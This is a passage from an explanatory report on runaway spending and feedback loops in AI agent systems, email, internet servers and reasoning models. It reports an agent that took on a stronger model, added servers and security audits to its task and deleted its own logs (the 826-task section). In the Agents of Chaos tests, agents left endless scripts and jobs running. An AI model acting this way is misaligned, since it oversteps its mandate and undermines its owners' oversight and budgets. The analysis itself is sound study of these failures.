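| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 9 | 10 | 91 | 820 | 66,430 |
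| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |

Most of the tasks are at the lowest level, so reducing the depth by one greatly reduces the cost. If each task is a 100-step run on Fable 5.2 with a working cache, its input costs $4.22. Input for the full tree of 820 tasks then costs $3,460, compared with $384 if the tree stops at depth 2.

Real trees are less regular, because a model decides each time whether to delegate and to how many subagents. With no depth limit, the expected total number of tasks depends on the average number of new tasks each one starts. If that average is 0.9, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten tasks. If it is one or more, the expected total has no upper limit.

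A flat group of agents can be expensive too. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, 2026) describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived "teammates" used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, or about 106 million each. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives every teammate its own context, so a teammate that stays active throughout the job can build up a long history.

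### Separate and shared limits

If the owner of the 820-task tree limits each agent to $5, the tree can still spend $4,100. Limiting the total to $5 requires all the agents to share one budget. The harness can keep one spending counter for the original task and check it before any descendant calls a model. Alternatively, each agent can give its children parts of its remaining allowance, so that their combined allowances never exceed what it had.

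In OpenClaw, Steinberger's open-source agent, subagents can by default delegate down to depth 5, and each agent can have five active children, according to *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. The documentation says the second limit prevents runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator (an agent that manages others). But each nested orchestrator gets its own allowance, so a full tree contains 3,906 agents, including the original. If each agent cost about $435 a day, as Steinberger's Codex agents did, the tree would cost $1.7 million a day. The account would almost certainly hit another limit first, but OpenClaw's default limits on depth and children would allow a tree of this size.

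Owners can lower the depth to 1, which leaves six agents, or raise the number of children to 20. The default seems to have loosened during 2026. CoderClaw is apparently a copy of OpenClaw from earlier in the year, and its documentation says subagents can't start others unless the owner changes a setting.

Codex has stricter limits. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default depth of 1 and a maximum of six agent threads open at once. It warns that raising the depth can turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out". Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* that nothing in Codex's earlier design stopped subagents from starting their own subagents indefinitely.

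A cap on open threads limits how fast the agents spend but not the total, because a new subagent can start whenever one finishes. Codex has an experimental feature that starts one subagent for every row of a spreadsheet, with a default limit of 30 minutes per subagent. A file with 1,000 rows could produce up to 500 hours of agent work. With six subagents running at a time, that would take about three and a half days without exceeding any of these limits.

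Claude Code's subagents share the main conversation's usage limits, so starting more of them uses up the owner's allowance faster but doesn't enlarge it. The owner can separately set a maximum number of turns for each kind of subagent. Until June 2026, a subagent couldn't start another one. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* reports that version 2.1.172 removed this restriction on 9 June and allowed five levels of nesting.

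Some products now start subagents without being asked. Codex used to do so only at the user's request, but Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) describes a new "proactive" mode in which it can start them without a request, still within the thread and depth caps. By September, OpenAI had documented similar behaviour for Ultra, its highest intelligence setting, while other settings still required an explicit request.

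Even a shared limit on model calls made through the harness can miss some spending. An agent may start a shell script that keeps running after the agent finishes, or one that calls a paid service directly, as in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026).

### The 826-task report

On 10 July 2026, a Codex user asked for a check of a product's interface. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that the agent created 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and extended the job to servers, login systems, security audits and release work. Cross also reports that the agent used an estimated $78,000 of tokens and deleted most of its own logs.

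Cross's account deserves little weight. It is the only one found, and it appeared on a site called Auton AI News 11 weeks after the event. Cross says the incident became public on 26 September, but no post by the user has been found. The missing logs would also make it hard for the user to prove what happened. According to Cross, about 2,550 older threads survived, but they contain only metadata.

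Cross blames the lack of a depth limit for the 826 tasks, but Codex could have created them all at depth 1 by replacing each subagent as it finished. The total is close to the 820 tasks in the formula's example, but this may be a coincidence, because Cross doesn't give the shape of the tree.

The cost, about $94 per task, is harder to judge. For comparison, Willison (2026) had Codex build a computer game in its Ultra mode, which relies heavily on subagents. This took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at OpenAI's API prices. If the default limit of six agents was in force and they spent at the same rate as Steinberger's agents, they would have needed a month to spend $78,000.

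Cross also reports that 104 of the tasks logged 147.9 billion tokens. Those tasks alone would be worth $320,000 at Steinberger's average cost of $2.16 per million tokens. But cmux's *How I used 367 billion tokens in 30 days* values a similar mixture of Codex and Claude Code use at about 23 cents per million, which would make them worth $34,000. The $78,000 falls between these values, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

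It is also unclear whether anyone paid this amount. The heavy user in cmux's article estimated 30 days of tokens at $85,000 but paid $7,400, because the work ran on 37 subscriptions and their limits were reset several times. Cross's figure is likewise an estimate, and the article mentions no invoice.

There is better evidence that Codex had created unwanted subtasks a few weeks earlier. In late June, users found that a single message could use up their entire allowance. *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI investigated and found a combination of faults, including automatic code reviews that ran too often, a problem in how Codex split up tasks, and repeated retries in the background. The article doesn't say how much each fault contributed, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent faults in its own product. It reversed the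 changes responsible and reset users' limits.

An older story is as poorly supported as Cross's. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* says that a recursion loop in Claude Code cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. That range is wide, and the original account of the incident hasn't been found.

### The $6,000 overnight loop

Claude Code's /loop command repeats a prompt at a chosen interval. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of checking a pull request every five minutes, answering review comments and fixing failed tests. The loop runs on the user's computer and stops when the computer is off. The user can also move the job to Anthropic's servers, where it runs until somebody turns it off.

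In a spring 2026 Reddit post, *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*, procrastinator_eng described setting Claude Opus 4.7 to check open pull requests every 30 minutes and forgetting about it. The loop ran 46 times over 26 hours. Together with a long analytics session that was still open, it cost roughly $6,000 before the user received an email saying the account had reached its limit.

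According to the post, the cost came from Anthropic's five-minute cache. The checks were half an hour apart, so the cache expired between them and each check had to store the entire conversation again, which grew to about 800,000 tokens. This made the loop expensive, but it doesn't explain $6,000. Even if all 46 checks had stored 800,000 tokens, the total would have been 36.8 million, which costs $368 at the Fable 5.2 rate of $10 per million. A check may involve several model calls, but the later ones can read from the cache at a small fraction of that price.

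An edit to the post helps explain the gap. The author meant the /loop feature by "one command", and loops were running in several sessions at once, on a local machine and on rented ones. It would take about 16 loops of the size described to reach $6,000, or fewer if the analytics session was expensive. The author checked local logs but shows no invoice, so the total is best treated as an anonymous user's estimate.

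Retellings omit this correction. AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* describes a single loop and one additional session. It also says that a limit of ten checks would have kept the cost under $1,500, which is roughly 10/46 of the total. But the early checks are the cheapest, and if the conversation grew steadily from almost nothing, the first ten would account for only about 5% of the loop's cost.

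A forgotten schedule doesn't quite fit the earlier definition of a runaway because it has no feedback path. The clock starts each check regardless of what the last one found, and the cost builds up much as it does with an idle rented server. A maximum number of checks would still stop it but, as the author points out, a limit on the turns within each check would not. The loop's built-in expiry after seven days would allow 336 checks at this interval. The author recommends adding "stop after 3 hours" to the prompt, which is sensible but depends on the model following that instruction.

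### Heartbeats and waiting

Some harnesses wake an agent at regular intervals to look for new work. Engineers call these wake-ups heartbeats. Most of them find nothing, but the model still has to read its context to find that out. An agent with a 50,000-token context that wakes every half hour reads 2.4 million tokens a day, which costs $19.20 on Fable 5.2 at full price. If the harness starts each heartbeat with a fresh context of 2,000 tokens, the daily cost falls to 77 cents.

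A harness can also restart an agent as soon as it stops. *The Coming Loop* describes a growing practice in which the harness checks whether the task is finished when the agent stops. If it isn't, the harness may continue the same session, start a new one, or send the work to another machine. This creates a feedback loop, because the end of one attempt can trigger the next.

Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* reports measurements from one such case. The software company had a Codex agent waiting for its subagents in "goal mode", which keeps the agent working until it meets a goal. Each time the model checked the subagents, found them still busy and ended its turn, Codex restarted it 0.03 seconds later. This happened 173 times in 48 minutes, with 120,000 to 470,000 tokens of context each time, until the model's provider refused further requests.

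Codex offered its sleep tool only to GPT-6 Astra by default, so most models had no way to pause. Goal mode also treated waiting as legitimate only if the model had checked on a running process. Relux Works estimated that an hour of waiting used between 83 and 188 million input tokens, when it could have used half a million. Most of those tokens came from the cache, and OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal input price for cached tokens. The cached price for GPT-6 Astra is $1 per million tokens, so an hour of waiting would cost at least $83 to $188.

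Over the summer, 52 of Relux Works' 3,808 Codex sessions used goal mode, and those 52 consumed half of the company's 59.2 billion input tokens. Some of this was surely useful work, since people choose goal mode for long tasks. Relux Works links its explanation to Codex's public source code, so other programmers can check the mechanism, but it hasn't published the session records behind the totals.

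An agent spends less when it waits for a notification instead of polling. It asks the harness to wake it when the subagents finish, then stops, so it makes no model calls in the meantime. Polling makes sense when nothing can send a notification, but the interval should suit the length of the job. Checking an hour-long job every 17 seconds takes about 200 checks, most of which return the same answer.

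Background features can also run more often than their designers intended. *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a feature that summarises activity on the user's screen. Its summary files had "10min" in their names, but for nine hours on 14 May it wrote one every minute. The user's logs show two summary sessions starting two minutes apart for the same ten-minute period, which suggests Chronicle was repeating work. The post includes hourly counts and log extracts but doesn't measure how much of the user's allowance the summaries consumed.

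### Hooks that trigger themselves

A hook is code that runs automatically when a particular event happens, such as an agent editing a file. If the hook causes the same kind of event, it can trigger itself. For example, a hook might ask a model to tidy every file after an edit. The tidying is also an edit, so the hook runs again. *AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight* (DevToolsPicks, 2026) lists this among the main causes of runaway bills, citing an Anthropic post-mortem of 28 April about a hook chain with no time or depth limit. That post-mortem could not be found, so the Anthropic example is weakly supported, although the mechanism is simple.

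In a better documented case, two useful tools triggered each other. YouMind's *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude*, a translated first-hand account, describes a company that had Claude review its code after every push (an upload of changes to the shared project). An agent fixed the problems the review found and pushed the fixes, which started another review.

The company also used stacked pull requests, in which each proposed change builds on the one before. Fixing an early change meant updating the later ones, and pushing those updates started more reviews. Spending exceeded $10,000 in about a day, and the company noticed only as it approached its organisation-wide spending limit. The author blamed the company's own setup even while seeking a refund, which makes the account more credible.

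The branching formula explains why stacking is dangerous here. Suppose 40% of reviews lead to a fix. If each fix starts one new review, each review leads to 0.4 others on average, and the activity soon dies out. If each fix starts three, the average is 1.2 and the number of reviews tends to grow. A longer stack can therefore cause a runaway loop even if the reviewer and the fixing agent behave exactly as before.

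The company could have broken the loop by ignoring pushes from the fixing agent, but then nothing would have reviewed the agent's fixes. It could have kept some of that checking by allowing, say, three automatic reviews per pull request and requiring a person to approve any more. The count has to be stored with the pull request, because a counter inside the review tool would reset at every push.

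## Automated systems that keep answering each other

One company owned both the reviewer and the fixing agent in that loop and could change either. Loops also form between systems with different owners, who may not know about each other's systems. Such a loop can form only if each system responds to the other's output and neither can detect that it is answering a machine.

Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, a study of internet servers, write the first condition as an equation. Let A(m) be the message that system A sends when it receives message m, and let B(m) be system B's reply to m. The two can loop if there is a message m for which

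**B(A(m)) = m**

System A receives message m and replies with A(m). System B receives that reply and sends m again, which puts both systems back where they started. The cycle can pass through several different messages before it returns to m. The repeated message doesn't have to be identical, as long as the other system treats it the same way.

Language models rarely send the same text twice, so the equation seldom holds exactly for agents. But a model can write a fitting reply to almost anything, which means nearly every message can trigger another. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 failures, 14 of which came from agent conversations with no turn limit.

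### Mail loops

Email had this problem decades before anyone built an agent. Suppose Ana and Ben each turn on an automatic holiday reply whose only rule is to answer every message. Ana emails Ben just before she leaves, and his program replies, "I'm away until the 20th". Her program answers that notice with its own, and his program answers hers. At one message every ten seconds, they exchange 8,640 messages a day.

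A loop gets worse if one message can trigger several. Programmers call this "sorcerer's apprentice mode". *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard also known as RFC 3834, defines it as a bug where one message causes many, each of which triggers the same bug. The standard covers holiday notices and other automatic replies to email.

The oldest fixes deal with failure notices, or bounces. A server that can't deliver a message has to notify the sender. Without a safeguard, a notice that also failed to arrive would trigger another notice, and so on. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for mail delivery, prevents this by requiring every bounce to have an empty return address and forbidding servers from sending a bounce about any message that has one. A failed message therefore produces at most one notice, and servers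 don't have to recognise a loop or remember earlier messages.

This rule can hide real faults, because a bounce that fails usually points to a badly configured server. Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, describes how the qmail software turned a failed bounce into a "double bounce", which went to the local administrator and could not bounce again. A normal message could become a bounce and a bounce could become a double bounce, but neither change could be reversed, so the chain had to end.

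Moore recommends labeling holiday notices and other automatic messages with a field called Auto-Submitted. An automatic reply should have the value "auto-replied", and a message that a program sends on its own, such as a nightly report, should have "auto-generated". Programs that answer mail should not reply to any message where the field has a value other than "no". Ana's program would detect the label on Ben's notice and not reply.

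The label only works if Ben's program adds it and Ana's program reads it. Moore also gives a rule that protects Ana even if Ben's program is badly written. A program should not send a holiday notice to the same sender more than once within several days, and Moore suggests a default of seven. If Ana's program follows this rule and Ben's follows none, the exchange ends when Ben's second notice arrives.

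Mail servers also count how many times a message has been passed along. Each server that handles it adds a "Received" line to the top, so a message circling among servers keeps collecting these lines. Klensin recommends rejecting a message only when it has many of them, normally at least 100, and calls the method "effective, although rarely optimal". The threshold is high because long routes can be legitimate, and Bernstein knew of messages that took 20 hops.

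Counting fails if something removes the stamps. Cisco, whose mail filter can delete Received lines, warns customers that doing so often leads to a bad loop. Counting also fails to catch Ana and Ben's loop, because each new holiday notice starts with no stamps and would never get near 100. In a support note for its mail server, the software company Axway distinguishes this kind of "message loop", in which the servers keep generating new messages, from a "routing loop", in which one message goes round and collects stamps.

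A loop can do enormous damage even if the hop counter stops it. In Bernstein's example, someone with three mail accounts wants every message to reach all three, and sets each account to forward to the other two. Each hop doubles the number of copies. With a limit of 50 hops, the original sender would receive 2^50 bounces, which is more than a quadrillion. Bernstein therefore calls hop counting "a weapon of last resort". In qmail, each forwarding account added its own address to the message and rejected any message that already contained it. If two of the three accounts did this, the message would bounce only a few times.

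### Servers that answer errors

Pan and colleagues found similar loops among servers that provide basic internet services, including DNS, which looks up the numeric address behind a website's name, and NTP, which sets computers' clocks. The usual cause is a server that replies to an error message with another error message. If two such servers start exchanging error messages, the exchange continues indefinitely.

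Each packet of data sent over the internet carries a number that works like the stamp count. Every router that forwards the packet lowers the number, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. But an error message is a new packet with a fresh count, so the limit doesn't apply to the loop as a whole.

An attacker can start a loop between two servers with one packet. The attacker sends server A a message with server B's address forged as the sender, and A replies to B. The servers then keep replying to each other with no further traffic from the attacker. *Loop DoS*, an announcement from CISPA, the German research centre where the study was done, warns that even the attacker can't stop the loop.

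The researchers couldn't test all of the billions of possible server pairs. They sent a few handwritten messages to each server and grouped the replies by meaning. Then they sent examples from each group back to all the servers to learn which kind of message produced which kind of reply. This gave them a graph in which any closed path was a possible loop, much like the graphs IAL-Scan builds from an agent's code. They checked samples by relaying messages between two servers and stopping after about 25 packets.

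95% of the sampled NTP pairs and about 70% of the sampled DNS pairs looped. From these rates, Pan and colleagues estimated that attackers could use about 296,000 servers this way.

The two servers don't have to provide the same service. In a laboratory test, the researchers sent an error message from a file-transfer server to a DNS server. The DNS server couldn't parse it and reported a format error. The file-transfer server couldn't parse that report either, so it sent back another error and the loop continued.

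Pan and colleagues mainly recommend that servers not answer error messages. Under the file-transfer standard, nobody was ever supposed to acknowledge an error message, but many servers did. Limiting replies per second helps less, because it may only slow the loop down, and an attacker can restart a stopped loop with another packet.

### The $23.7 million book

A loop can also push a number up instead of repeating the same message. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Eisen, describes a case from April 2011 in which two Amazon sellers were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91.

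Eisen watched the prices for more than a week and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its good reviews to attract a buyer, and needed enough margin to buy profnath's copy if an order came in.

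One full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, which is about 1.2684. After n rounds, a starting price P has become

**P × 1.2684^n**

The price rises by about 27% a round and doubles roughly every three days. It would fall if the product of the two multipliers were below 1.

Eisen's figures are consistent with each other. Starting from $1,730,045.91, the two rules take bordeebook's price to $2,788,232 and then to $3,536,674. Eisen saw prices of nearly $2.8 million the next day, and $3,536,675.57 by that evening. Eight more rounds give about $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Rounding in the multipliers can explain the difference. At one round a day, the price would have needed about 51 days to climb from $135 to that peak, so the loop probably began in late February.

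On 19 April somebody evidently noticed, because profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The sellers lost a possible sale at most, so the loop wasn't a runaway in the sense used here. But it ran for weeks without anyone at either business checking the result, and a $1,000 limit on book prices would have stopped it within nine days.

### Four attempts to make agents loop

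In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to create loops between language-model agents. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing a group of OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The two agents in the loop experiments, Ash and Flux, ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

The idea came from a false alarm. Some of the agents had been replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It then turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. Without that person, the conversation might have ended by itself. The researchers thought a real loop would make an interesting experiment, so they designed four tests in which someone other than the agents' owner gave the instructions.

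In the first test, a researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, and reported that the files were stable.

The second test was designed to draw Ash into a loop. Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file for changes, so every check would create a new change to find. Ash wrote two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and did not loop itself. It announced that the setup was complete, but both scripts were infinite loops with no exit condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

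Next, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their projects. Flux received its own Discord messages as input and responded as though a second copy of itself had written them. It posted its source code publicly so that the supposed copy could compare. Ash described the mistake accurately but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

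The fourth test produced a lasting loop. The researcher told both agents that whenever one posted a message, the other should reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The conversation turned into a project, and the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. Flux also scheduled a job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

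The nine-day loop is less alarming than it sounds, because the agents had been told to keep replying. When left to their own judgment in the first and third tests, they stopped within minutes. The scripts and the scheduled job are more worrying. In the second test, the researcher asked for a check on one file, and the owner ended up with two permanent processes. Such scripts use no tokens unless they call a model, but they take up the machine's resources until someone finds them.

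### The $47,000 conversation

A much more expensive exchange is now a standard warning about agents. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, a marketing newsletter, traces it to a 2025 article by the engineer Teja Kusireddy in the online publication Towards AI. A team had built a system of four agents for research, analysis, verification and summaries. The analysis agent asked the verification agent for clarification. The verification agent replied with further instructions, the analysis agent expanded its work and asked for confirmation, and the verification agent requested more changes. According to the newsletter, this continued for 11 days and the bill reached $47,000.

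The mechanism is plausible, because a checking agent can always find something else to check and an analysing agent can always add more analysis. In this account, neither agent had the job of declaring the work finished.

The versions closest to Kusireddy's article describe a conversation, but in some other retellings all four agents were retrying a task. Data Party THU appears to repost the account in the first person in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, and blames an infinite conversation loop that ran for 11 days. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) also describes a conversation, and attributes the system to a company called GetOnStack.

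The amounts are harder to accept. The newsletter lists weekly bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, or $21,342 less than the reported total of $47,000. There may have been a fifth week, since Data Party THU's version says the cost reached $18,400 in week four and "ultimately" $47,000. But ZenML says the $47,000 was spent within four weeks.

The loop also can't explain the early growth. If it stopped at the end of the fourth week, it began in the middle of the third, after the weekly bill had risen from $127 to $891. If there was a fifth week, the loop began even later. The team reportedly attributed the rising cost to a growing number of users, which may have been right for the first two weeks.

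GetOnStack has a commercial reason to tell the story, because it later developed a platform for running such systems. None of these versions includes an invoice or a log. But Kusireddy is a named person writing about the team's own system, so the story is better supported than Axios's $500 million month. It is reasonable to believe that two agents ran up a large bill by talking to each other, and to treat $47,000 as a rough total for the project.

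If the loop did cost $47,000 in 11 days, it averaged $4,273 a day. The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux used about 6,700 tokens a day, which would have cost 27 cents a day even if the provider had billed them all as output at Fable 5.2's rate.

This comparison probably understates how many tokens Ash and Flux used. OpenClaw sends an agent's instruction files to the model on every turn. If those files contained 10,000 tokens, 60,000 tokens would cover at most six requests, too few for a nine-day conversation that produced a protocol. The figure more likely counts only the text of the messages. If there were 200 messages of 300 tokens each, the formula for a growing history gives about 8 million input tokens. At Fable 5.2's full price, those would cost $64, or about $7 a day.

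The table compares the two conversations at the same price per token. The Discord column is based on an assumed 200 messages, and the other column shows one combination that would roughly produce the reported cost.

| | Ash and Flux | The $47,000 loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time between messages | 65 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Average tokens per request | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Input cost per day, no caching | $7 | $4,320 |

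Most of the difference in cost comes from reply speed. Replying every 16 seconds instead of every 65 minutes multiplies the cost by 243, while the longer history multiplies it by only 2.5. A chat that feels slow to a person can run for a week at little cost, but two agents that pass messages directly have nothing to slow them down.

Two agents would still have had trouble spending this much, because each would have had to cost nearly five times as much per day as one of Steinberger's Codex agents. With a working cache, the input in the right-hand column would cost only about $108 a day. The team must have used little caching, run many copies of the conversation at once, or paid for something besides tokens.

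### Shopkeepers that talked all night

Anthropic saw a loop of this kind in its own office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the company ran with Andon Labs, which built the hardware and software. A Claude model called Claudius was the shopkeeper. In the second phase, another agent, called Seymour Cash, became chief executive and set sales targets for Claudius, and the two discussed business in a Slack channel.

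Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been chatting all night. The conversations had drifted from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". In the excerpt Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius answers with what it calls its ultimate final response and conclusion.

Both agents wrote as if they were finishing, but each announcement was still a message, and the other agent answered it. People can also get stuck politely thanking each other, but they get tired and stop. Claudius and Cash also ran on the same underlying model, so neither was likely to find the other's messages strange.

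The figure of 12 hours and 47 minutes for the conversation's length deserves little trust because it comes from the agents' own messages, in which they also claimed an "infinite pipeline" of business across four continents. Anthropic doesn't give a cost. Two agents that wrote one 300-token message a minute for that long, with 10,000 tokens of instructions, would spend about $766 on input with Fable 5.2 at full price, or about $22 with a working cache. By the agents' own count, the shop's revenue over the period was $527.

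Anthropic eventually solved the problem with what it calls more aggressive prompting. That seems to have been enough for an office shop whose staff checked on it every morning. But prompting isn't an effective limit, because the agents still decided when to stop.

### Which mail fixes work for agents

The 2004 rules already cover an agent that answers email, because Moore's definition of an automatic responder includes a program that analyses an incoming message and chooses its reply accordingly. Such an agent should label its replies "auto-replied" and not answer labelled messages. The harness can do both without involving the model. But Moore left instant messaging out of the rules, and the agents at Anthropic and in *Agents of Chaos* were exchanging messages on Slack and Discord.

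Refusing to answer machines is also too strict for agents that are supposed to work together. Claudius couldn't have reported to Cash under that rule. A narrower rule would forbid replies to only one type of message, like a bounce with its empty return address. OpenClaw has something close to this for heartbeats. When an agent wakes up and finds nothing to do, it replies "HEARTBEAT_OK", and OpenClaw discards the reply. Two agents could end a conversation the same way. This would be less reliable than a bounce because the model might not send the closing message, whereas a mail server puts the empty address on every bounce automatically.

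Flux's argument with itself would have been simpler to prevent. Discord had tagged the messages with Flux's own user ID, so the harness could have dropped them before they reached the model. qmail's forwarding accounts made the same check by looking for their own address.

Moore's seven-day rule needs some adapting for AI agents. A holiday program sends the same notice each time, so repeats are easy to hold back. Ash and Flux wrote something new in every message, so a harness would have to count replies to the same partner, whatever they contained.

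A count like this is agents' closest equivalent to the Received stamp, and many harnesses already limit the number of turns. Like the count of automatic reviews on a pull request, it must be stored outside any single run, either in the messages themselves or in a record that both agents' harnesses can read. If one message can start several conversations, the harnesses must also limit branching.

The counter should probably return to zero whenever a person writes. With a limit of 20 messages, it would have ended the nine-day relay on the first day if the messages came quickly, or on the second if they came hourly. It would rightly have let the earlier conversation continue, because a person was keeping it going.

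## Overthinking inside a single response

Researchers say a model is overthinking when, within a single response, it writes far more reasoning than the problem needs or keeps reasoning without ever reaching an answer. A limit on steps or messages can't interrupt this, because a harness can count a response only after it arrives.

### Reasoning as a paid product

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. If asked whether 391 is prime, such a model might try a few small divisors, find that 17 × 23 = 391, check the multiplication, and then answer no. The working helps because a model generates text one token at a time, and each new token can build on the ones before it.

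Providers charge for this reasoning at the output rate, as Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Exstill*, a paper about a chip for running language models. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 40 cents. The 400-step run priced earlier used 500 output tokens per step, which cost $8 in total. At 10,000 per step, the output would cost $160. The input for that run costs $40.64 with a working cache, so reasoning would make up about four fifths of the bill, even if none of it stayed in the history.

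Customers often can't read the reasoning they pay for. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares this reasoning to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the buyer can't tell how much of the work was necessary even after it is done.

Every response contains a feedback path, because the model generates each token from the text so far, including its own output. A maximum output length normally sets an effective limit on the response. A response that loops until it reaches 30,000 tokens costs $1.20 on Fable 5.2. This failure is cheap unless a program sends thousands of such requests or the harness retries whenever a response ends without an answer.

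### Repetition, circling and surplus

A response can be too long in three ways. In verbatim repetition, the model writes the same words repeatedly. In circular reasoning, it rewords the same few steps and gets no closer to an answer. In unneeded reasoning, it reaches an answer and stops, but a much shorter attempt would also have reached it.

A program can find verbatim repetition by comparing strings of text. Circular reasoning is harder to find because the wording changes, so the program would have to compare meanings. Unneeded reasoning shows up only when someone reruns the problem with less reasoning and gets the same answer.

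### Why repeated text keeps repeating

The classic experiment on verbatim repetition predates reasoning models. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) took a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles, gave it one sentence repeated up to 100 times, and measured the probability it assigned to each token at each repetition. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

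After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time. Further repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off, even for the random strings. The probabilities rose fastest for sentences to which the model initially assigned a high probability. A model's own output tends to consist of such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating itself.

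A small rise in the probability of repeating each token can make a loop much longer. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and each has a 99% chance of matching the earlier copy. The whole sentence then has a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of repeating, and the model writes about 4.5 more copies on average before it stops repeating. At 99.9% per token it writes about 50 more copies, and at 99.99% about 500. If the model always takes the most likely token, it may keep repeating until it reaches a limit.

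People almost never repeat themselves like this; only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text used for training repeated the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns copying as a shortcut, since names and phrases recur in normal writing. They trained the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalized it unless the probability it gave the sentence fell with each copy. The model then repeated itself less without getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

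The researchers supplied the first repetitions themselves, so the experiment explains why a loop continues but not what starts one in a real response.

### Avoiding the hard step

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for that starting point. They gave open reasoning models the problems from two years of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

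All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures. At temperature zero, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a version with 32 billion in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, was trained to imitate responses from the larger QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. If it had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so the difference must come from something it failed to learn. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped far more on the 20 hardest problems (51%) than on the 20 easiest (13%).

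Pipis and colleagues argue that the student avoids steps it hasn't learned well. At some point in a proof, say, the teacher usually takes a difficult step forward, but occasionally goes back and restates the problem. Let p be the probability that the teacher goes back. If the student can't tell which of n possible steps forward is correct, the best it can do in training is to divide the remaining probability among them, giving each (1 − p)/n. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its full probability. It is therefore the student's most likely choice whenever

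**p > (1 − p)/n**

If the teacher goes back 30% of the time, this holds for any n of three or more. A student that always picks its most likely step then never makes progress, even though the teacher does 70% of the time.

To test this, the researchers trained a small model on mazes written as text. In each maze, a path leads from the start to a junction with five corridors, one of which leads to the goal. Each step of a route in the training data had a 70% chance of moving towards the goal and a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. It is hard for a model to learn from such examples which corridor to enter, but the steps after that are easy to learn.

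At temperature zero, the trained model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, compared with 20% for picking a corridor at random. In mazes with shorter corridors, where the right choice was easier to learn, it hardly looped and its accuracy was nearly perfect.

Raising the temperature got the model out of the loop but didn't teach it how to find the correct route. When the training routes sometimes included wrong corridors, the model solved 72% of the mazes at a temperature of 1, and its routes averaged 67.4 tokens. A model that had learned perfectly would have needed 24.6.

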